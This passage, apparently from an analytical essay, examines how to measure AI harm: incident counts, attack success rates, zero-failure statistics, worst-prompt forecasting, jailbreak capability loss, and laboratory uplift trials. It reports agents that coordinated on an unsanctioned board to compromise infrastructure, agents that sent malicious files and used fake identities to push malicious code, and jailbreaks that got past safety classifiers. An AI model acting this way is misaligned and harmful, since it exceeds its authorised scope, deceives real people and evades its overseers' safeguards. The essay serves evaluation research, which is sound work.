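The numbers again depend on the unit. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 are 58% of the agents on the board. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, they are 0.8% to 3.5% of all the agents. The attack could also be counted as a single incident.

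The last count may be the most informative statistically, because the agents influenced each other. METR found that after one agent made a breakthrough, the share of active board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. An error margin that treated the 700 as independent observations would be much too narrow. In a rerun without the board, the number might have been close to zero.

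The conditions were also far from ordinary use:

- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 22% of the tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.
- About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.
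- Some agents had enough budget to run for days.

OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during this test, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This is OpenAI's own result, and the word "can" suggests that the fall isn't always so large. But if a model's failure rate on the same tasks can vary a hundredfold with the instructions and software around it, the July figures can't be assumed to apply to customers' use.

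OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of circumstances. That seems fair for the whole sequence, but its parts were less unusual. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that the agents had probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators would need to search the training data to establish how often similar incidents had occurred.

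OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This internal use was closer to deployment than the July test was, but OpenAI's staff are a small and unusual group of users.

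### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that its agents had acted against real people and organisations. The agents' task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. These actions included contacting strangers and sending them malicious files. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

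| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The overall rate of 8% of runs depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five models. With the same number of runs for each model, and at these same rates, the average would have been 3.4%. The zero rates are weak evidence of safety because those five models had fewer than nine runs each on average.

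The runs weren't independent either. AISI explains that most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Even the 21% is therefore not a stable property of Mythos 5, and repeating the test could easily give a very different number.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also appeared in runs where the agent had what it needed. AISI hasn't determined to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional, and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

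AISI claims that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and 122 runs are enough to support that, since a single clear case shows that something can happen. Scientific American reports that AISI regarded the Mythos 5 sequence as its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Estimating a rate for deployment would require a sample of deployed agents doing their users' actual tasks with their usual safeguards.

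### How often deployed agents take irreversible actions

The best public data on what agents do in ordinary use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from the traffic of customers who build their own products on Claude, and had Claude classify each one. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

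An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful, since most emails to customers are presumably intended. The 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, is closer to a count of times when a mistake would be hard to undo. The study did not try to measure how often agents made such mistakes.

Anthropic could not link customers' calls into sessions, so its study does not measure the share of sessions with an irreversible action. If every session had 50 calls, that share could range from 0.8% to 40%, depending on how the irreversible actions cluster. It would be 33% if they occurred independently. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as those that edit code, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample.

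The oversight figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where Anthropic's researchers, checking by hand, found none. Human involvement was also lower for the most complex goals, where more could go wrong unnoticed, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest.

Most agents work for much shorter periods than those in the July test. In Claude Code, where Anthropic can see whole sessions, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns was much higher, and it rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A failure that appears only after hours of work would be almost absent from an average over all turns, and it would become more common if more people gave agents long jobs.

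Real traffic also contains tests. In one of the groups of actions with the highest risk scores, agents built hidden ways to steal access keys and disguised them as normal features. Anthropic believes many such cases were security evaluations, but it couldn't separate them from real use. An analyst who counted every dangerous-looking action as harm would therefore include some security tests in the count.

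## Rare failures, repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate (ASR) can be falsely reassuring. The test may be too small to reveal a rare failure, or its tasks may be too short to reveal one that appears only after hours of agent work. Real attackers may also keep trying until they find an attack that the testers missed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each of *n* independent prompts with probability *p*. The probability that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

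(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known to statisticians as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and said it is valid for *n* above 30.

For 520 prompts the rule gives 0.58%, and the exact limit is the 0.57% quoted earlier. Even if the prompts were a representative sample of real use, a test with no failures would still be compatible with about 574,000 harmful outputs in 100 million uses. To lower that limit to 100 harmful outputs, a tester would need about 3 million prompts without a failure. A bank of attacks isn't a representative sample, so without a further assumption, a test with no failures puts no limit on the rate of harm in real use.

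The 574,000 figure is an upper limit and would be a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits, which people use to be cautious, can backfire when used in further predictions, and that supposedly neutral priors, or starting assumptions, can give conflicting results. Here, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected 192,000 harmful outputs, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 96,000. Drug safety has the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance uses 3/*n* for side effects that nobody saw in the trials, which can make them look more common than they are.

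### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, approaches the problem differently in a preprint from July 2026. Suppose a model's harm rate is either *p*₁, which is too high, or *p*₀, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

The odds that the rate is too high after a test with no failures are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a 44% chance afterward.

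To get Λ down to some target τ, a tester needs

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Kaur also calculates the chance of false certification, in which a model with a given harm rate still produces a clean result. The last column below assumes the acceptable rate is half the rate in the first column.

| Harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to get that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a tenfold change in the odds |
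|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A bank the size of AdvBench is large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate on prompts like its own, so Kaur thinks critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks worthless. But if a model fails once in 10,000 prompts, the same bank will show no failures 19 times in 20.

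The change in the odds that a regulator needs depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs a hundredfold change. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as an illustrative limit on how many anyone could run. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even a clean result on all of them would not halve the odds, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare. The preprint doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is that rare.

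Comparing two models takes more prompts than ruling out a high harm rate for a single model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%.

Kaur's claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure is easy to misread, because both results can favour the same rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, one failure also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five. If the lower rate is always half the higher, the two results favour different rates only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. The clean result remains the stronger evidence until the higher rate falls to about 0.13%, below which one failure is stronger. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, a single reproduced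 failure nearly settles it, and a clean result provides almost no evidence.

### Discrimination between safe and unsafe models

The same formula works for a skilled tester who adapts to the model's replies, with *q*₁ and *q*₀ replacing *p*₁ and *p*₀. Here *q*₁ is the chance that the tester's procedure gets a harmful output from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ is the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. The rates below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

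| Procedure, with no success | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Change in the odds towards safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3-fold |
| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 10% | 9-fold |
| Five adaptive campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6-fold |
| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | None |

One failed campaign of a kind that distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts. Five failed campaigns of a kind that breaks nearly every model provide less evidence than that one, though both kinds have an ASR of 90% against unsafe models. Kaur concludes that ASR alone is the wrong measure of how much a test can prove. A model may be acceptable even if 90% of campaigns succeed against it, because a judge may score an output as harmful when the model knows too little to help anyone cause harm.

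To use this formula, a tester has to run the procedure on a model known to be dangerous. Laboratories often have such a model but almost never report results for it in this way. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial, and counting each message as a separate trial would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

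### Clustering

All these calculations assume independent prompts, and prompt banks contain many near-copies. AdvBench's 24 requests for bomb-making instructions aren't 24 separate pieces of evidence, since a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With *m* = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153. The upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%, or from 574,000 to 1.9 million harmful outputs in 100 million uses. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a model that lets the failure rate vary between families.

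A tester who sees no failures can't estimate ρ, because there is no evidence of whether failures come in groups. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports separate upper limits for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, because none of the children in three dental trials had an adverse event. The same method applied to 520 prompts in families of 25 gives upper limits on the failure rate of 0.57%, 7.2% and 13%. The true correlation in a prompt bank is unlikely to be 1, but the limits vary so much that a developer should say which correlation it assumed.

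Several responses to one prompt are another kind of cluster. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that the judge rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but as Kaur points out, it didn't report how many of them received that rating. The rate per response could range from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts drew one such response, to 1.2%, if each drew five.

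### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Repeated sampling can also reveal failures that a single output per prompt misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. For each request, the study compared one greedy output, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled outputs.

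| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Qwen2.5 did, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful answers to more of them. A developer who chose between the two models based on a handful of outputs would not see this reversal.

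The right-hand column is a best-of-10,000 score, so it is far higher than the share of individual outputs that were harmful. It is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would find a "harmful" output for 63% of requests even if every output were harmless. Olmo 3's low figure shows that the judge made fewer mistakes than that on Olmo's outputs, but it may have made more on the other models'. Angell and colleagues set a fairly high threshold, but they used StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge, and most of the outputs that judge flagged were harmless in the human check described earlier.

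### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 outputs for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output using less. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for the difference between the two versions.

1. They run the model on safe and unsafe examples, record its internal activations, and subtract one average from the other. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful outputs more likely.
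2. They bring the unsafe version closer to the original, either by blending the two models' word probabilities or by letting the original take over after the first few words.
3. They try many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that should give the least noisy estimates.
4. They draw outputs from the chosen version, have the judge score them, and give each harmful output a weight.

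The weight is the probability of that exact output under the original model, *p*(*x*), divided by its probability under the unsafe version, *q*(*x*). The estimate from *k* outputs is

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful output once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. Among 500 outputs from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. A tester who drew 500 outputs from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful output.

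In the experiments, the method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. It is less dependable if the original model is harmful in a way that the unsafe version rarely is, because most runs will miss that behavior. It also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before they answer.

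Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a further reduction in rollouts on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. They blend the model in varying proportions with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse, measure how often the blends comply, and extend the trend to the original. They tested whether the method could distinguish prompts that succeed at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never do. A method can do this well and still get the probabilities wrong.

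Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully with the original wording, but a 19% chance with the most successful rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be almost useless for predicting how a model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

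### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer who has tested only a few hundred prompts might still want to know how bad the most effective prompt among millions will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

They start with each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one output shows the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score

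ψ = −log(−log *p*).

For the highest-scoring prompts, they assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, written *Q*(*n*), then satisfies log(1/*n*) = *a* *Q*(*n*) + *b*, so

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

(The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in this last step, which doesn't follow from the line above.) The paper fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and converts the predicted score back to a probability using exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

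In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. If that factor is one half, a forecast might look like this:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer that ran 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failures, but the most effective of 100,000 prompts would cause a failure one time in ten.

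Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used samples of 900 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 prompts was to elicit the instructions, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

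The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These forecasts are useful as warnings, but a safety case shouldn't depend on a single one.

Most of the tests also measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than estimating the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

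Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares its method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison is a good one, partly because it also shows how the forecasts could be wrong, since lakes often have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, while deployed models receive billions. They also assumed that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt, and they name both issues as open problems.

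### The case for worst-case testing

Security researchers have good reason to doubt any forecast that treats attacks as random draws, because attackers look for a method that works and then reuse it.

Suppose a model fully resists nine of ten known jailbreaks, and the tenth works 90% of the time. If attackers choose among the ten at random, 9% of their attempts succeed, and a developer that measures its traffic perfectly will report 9%. If somebody then posts the tenth jailbreak on a forum, the success rate could rise to 90% within days, with no change to the model. Easier success may also attract people who hadn't tried before, which would increase the number of attempts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved similarly after one of them made a breakthrough.

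Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why more data doesn't solve this. They write mostly about image classifiers, but their reasoning also applies to adversarial prompts. A defender can collect samples of attacks and train against them if attackers choose their methods without regard to the defender's model, because the attacks then follow a fixed distribution. But if attackers adapt their methods to the model, each new defence changes the attacks, and there is no fixed distribution to sample from. The past prevalence of successful attacks then reflects what attackers did against the old defences.

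In one reported result on an artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. A determined person may therefore be able to break a model whenever they like, even if its average failure rate is very low.

On this view, an ASR doesn't need to estimate prevalence, because its purpose is to show what an attacker could do. If a tester gets harmful answers to 30% of a set of goals, and the judge is right, a real attacker with the same access and resources can do at least as well on those goals. That is worth knowing even if no one has tried yet, since waiting for real traffic to reveal the problem could be disastrous if the goal is to build a biological weapon.

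I find this argument convincing as a defence of adversarial testing, but it supports high ASRs much better than low ones.

A low score on a fixed bank shows that most of the attacks in the bank failed, but attackers who adapt would be expected to try others. To estimate the worst case, a tester has to let the attacker adapt and report how much time, skill and access the attacker had.

Attackers also have limits, and may not try to get past the model's safeguards at all. Gilmer and colleagues criticize researchers for worrying about subtly altered stop signs that fool self-driving cars, since anyone can knock a stop sign over. Someone who wants harmful text might switch to an open-weight model without safeguards. Defenders can also make attacks harder, for example by banning an account after its first attempt, which leaves the attacker far fewer than 10,000 tries. Companies knowingly use imperfect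 malware detectors where attackers have little to gain from evading them.

### How often the attacker is present

Gilmer and colleagues disagreed about how to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack. The main text argues that a defence which increases errors on ordinary inputs should be assumed to make a system less secure, because an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until one fails. In a separate subsection, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that the total number of possible errors matters less to security than whether attackers can easily find and repeat them, and that standard test sets often don't reflect the conditions in which people use a model.

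Goodfellow wants testers to approximate those conditions, including how often an attacker is present. It is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. In his example, a defended image classifier made more errors than an undefended one on ordinary images but fewer under attack, so it was the better choice only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was not the best choice at any share of attacks.

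The same calculation works for language models. Suppose model A complies with 1% of plain harmful requests and 60% of those from adaptive attackers, while model B complies with 3% and 20%. If a share π of harmful requests comes from adaptive attackers, the two models comply equally often when

1% × (1 − π) + 60% × π = 3% × (1 − π) + 20% × π,

which gives π = 4.8%. In the earlier example with three strata, jailbreak attempts made up 2% of harmful requests, so model A would produce fewer harmful outputs. If an adaptive attacker's success does ten times as much damage as any other, the break-even share falls to 0.5%, and model B is the better choice.

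Someone who takes the security argument seriously will object that π can change. If a company releases model A because attackers are rare, the 60% success rate of attacks on it may attract more of them. Goodfellow's approach can account for this if the developer compares the models over a range of values for π, including values well above the current one, rather than relying on a single measurement from last month's traffic.

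### Which decisions need which figure

A developer needs a worst-case figure when a single success would be intolerable or when attackers can easily repeat a success. Examples include releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, and giving an agent that reads strangers' emails access to a company's passwords. A developer also needs one when checking whether a fix for a jailbreak works, because people who used the original jailbreak will try variations. In the weapons case, the figure should be the chance of at least one success over all the attempts that determined people might make.

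Prevalence is the right figure for decisions that depend on how much harm is happening. A company can't use the success rate of its best attacker to work out how many reviewers to hire or whether to spend more of its safety budget on fraud than on harassment. A regulator who wants to know whether a new rule reduced harm needs counts from before and after. Prevalence also matters more for failures such as sycophancy, which usually involve no attacker.

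Some decisions need both attack tests and data on ordinary use. A stricter filter might stop half of all adaptive attacks but also block one honest user in 200. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage a successful attacker could do, how many attackers there are and how many honest people use the product.

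## From a harmful answer to harm done

The damage a successful attacker does depends on what happens after the judge records a success. In the hypothetical million conversations at the start, 300 harmful outputs led to 3 cases of harm, but no evidence supports that ratio.

That step has several parts. The answer has to be correct and specific enough to use, and it has to give the person something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The person then has to act on it, get past whatever stands in the way (an account ban, a supplier who asks questions, a technique that takes months to learn) and injure someone. As a product of conditional probabilities,

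P(added harm | recorded success) = *c* × *u* × *a* × *b* × *i*.

| Term | Condition, given all the earlier ones | Invented value | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | The answer is correct and specific | 50% | Tests of jailbroken models, ratings of their answers |
| *u* | It adds something the person couldn't easily get | 30% | Trials with novices, mainly in biology |
| *a* | The person acts on it | 10% | Individual cases |
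| *b* | They get past bans and other barriers | 40% | Individual cases, and a laboratory trial for part of the work |
| *i* | Somebody is injured | 50% | Individual cases |

With these values, 1,000 recorded successes lead to 3 injuries, even though every term is at least 10%. Researchers have measured versions of *c* and *u*. For the other three terms, there are documented cases of misuse but no denominator to turn them into a rate, and nobody seems to have published a rate that covers harmful answers in general.

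Each term has to be conditional on the earlier ones, because people who get through one stage are more likely to get through the next. Suppose that 90 of 100 people with a useful answer are idly curious and have a 10% chance of getting through each of the last three stages, while the other 10 are determined and have an 80% chance at each. The average chance per stage is 17%, and cubing it gives an estimate of 0.5% for all three stages. The correct figure is 5.2%, about ten times as high.

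Some risk models already have this structure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the damage per successful attack. It ties several steps to the same hacking benchmarks, which captures some of the dependence between them. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) rates model-written protocols for biological weapons by multiplying the estimated chances of success for each step. It reports that errors of about 10% in these estimates change the score by only about 1%. That may hold when the errors cancel out, but if the estimates for 20 steps were all 10% too high, the product would be almost seven times the correct value.

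*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar product for biological attacks, but gives no values for the number of attempts or the casualties. It notes that a lot of help with the information stages may barely raise the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain very hard. This is right in absolute terms. If the information stages succeed 20% of the time and the physical stages 1% of the time, the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, and a model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the total to only 0.8%. But that still quadruples the risk per attempt, which matters if one attack could kill thousands of people.

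### Successes that help nobody

The value of *c* depends on what the judge accepted. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of standards. The loosest counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a wrong one. The strictest requires the answer to be relevant, factually correct, in the right order and complete enough to carry out. Under the strictest standard, *c* is close to 1 by definition, but a tester who uses it may overlook answers that fall short of it and that the model should still have refused.

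*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) lists useless answers that turn up in real attacks. Some repeat the prompt, some respond to the wording of the jailbreak and ignore the request, and some make no sense. Others give worthless advice such as "Fill a bottle with water and it's a bomb".

Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three models and used StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale to score how useful the answers would be to an attacker. On GPT-4o, only six of the jailbreaks averaged more than 0.3. The scores were usually well below those in the papers that introduced the jailbreaks. However, an attacker who used the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95, so the low averages don't mean a persistent attacker would fail.

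One reason for the low scores is that a jailbreak can make a model less competent. A poor answer from a safety-trained model could reflect unwillingness or inability, so Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to separate them. In one, they applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers willingly. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that most often got safety-trained models to answer also tended to lower GPT-4o's exam scores and the quality of Dolphin's answers.

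### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of competence its name and measured it on questions with known answers. Grading bomb instructions takes an expert, and even an expert can't tell how good the instructions would have been without the jailbreak. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. The tax is

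(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy,

where jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered. This makes it a direct measurement of part of *c*, though on harmless questions.

Llama 3.1 70B normally answers 93.9% of the school mathematics questions correctly. Under PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, so one can't infer answer quality from the attack success rate. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones.

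Souly and colleagues, by contrast, had found PAIR to be one of the most useful jailbreaks. The two results may be compatible, because a request for a scam letter can be reworded somewhat and still ask for the same thing, whereas changing one number in a mathematics problem changes its answer. Nikolić and colleagues told the second model not to change the question itself, but this may not always have worked. StrongREJECT also gives credit for convincing answers, even though these can be wrong.

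The most recent large test suggests that the loss of capability caused by jailbreaking has nearly disappeared for some uses of strong models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked them harmless biology questions from five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. In a separate test on 25 harmful biology prompts, the same attack got past Anthropic's safety classifiers at least 92% of the time.

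These results seem to contradict the finding that larger models did no better, but the jailbreaks were different. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the request in a code, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. None uses a second model to rewrite the request, as PAIR does, so the experiment doesn't show whether that tax has fallen too.

The tax is also still larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested only Anthropic's models, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past the company's current classifiers. They also scored each jailbreak by the best of ten ways of asking, which suits a worst-case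 estimate but overstates what an ordinary user would get. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and that seems right for 2026 models, even though the tax hasn't disappeared everywhere.

An ASR can therefore fall while the number of useful harmful answers rises. If 30% of jailbreak attempts succeed against an old model and 40% of the resulting answers are useful, 12% of attempts produce a useful answer. If only 20% succeed against its successor but 90% of the answers are useful, 18% of attempts do. The tax also applies only to people who use a jailbreak. In the earlier example with three strata, plain harmful requests produced more than three times as many harmful outputs as jailbreaks did, and the answers to those plain requests would be as good as the model could make them.

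### Novices in a laboratory

The term *u* concerns uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless stand-in, without an instructor, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

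The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. With nine successes in total, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. People with models also did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

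In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that model access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, again with an interval that includes no effect. Compounding the per-task ratio over three tasks would therefore be a mistake, since it would suggest that the models nearly tripled the chance of finishing.

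The trial covers only some of the steps from a harmful answer to harm. All the participants had already agreed to do the work, and they had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not measure how many people would try or whether they could get the materials. The researchers had also arranged for participants to use models without safety classifiers, so nobody had to get past those.

In a study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much greater uplift on computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most participants (89.6%) reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

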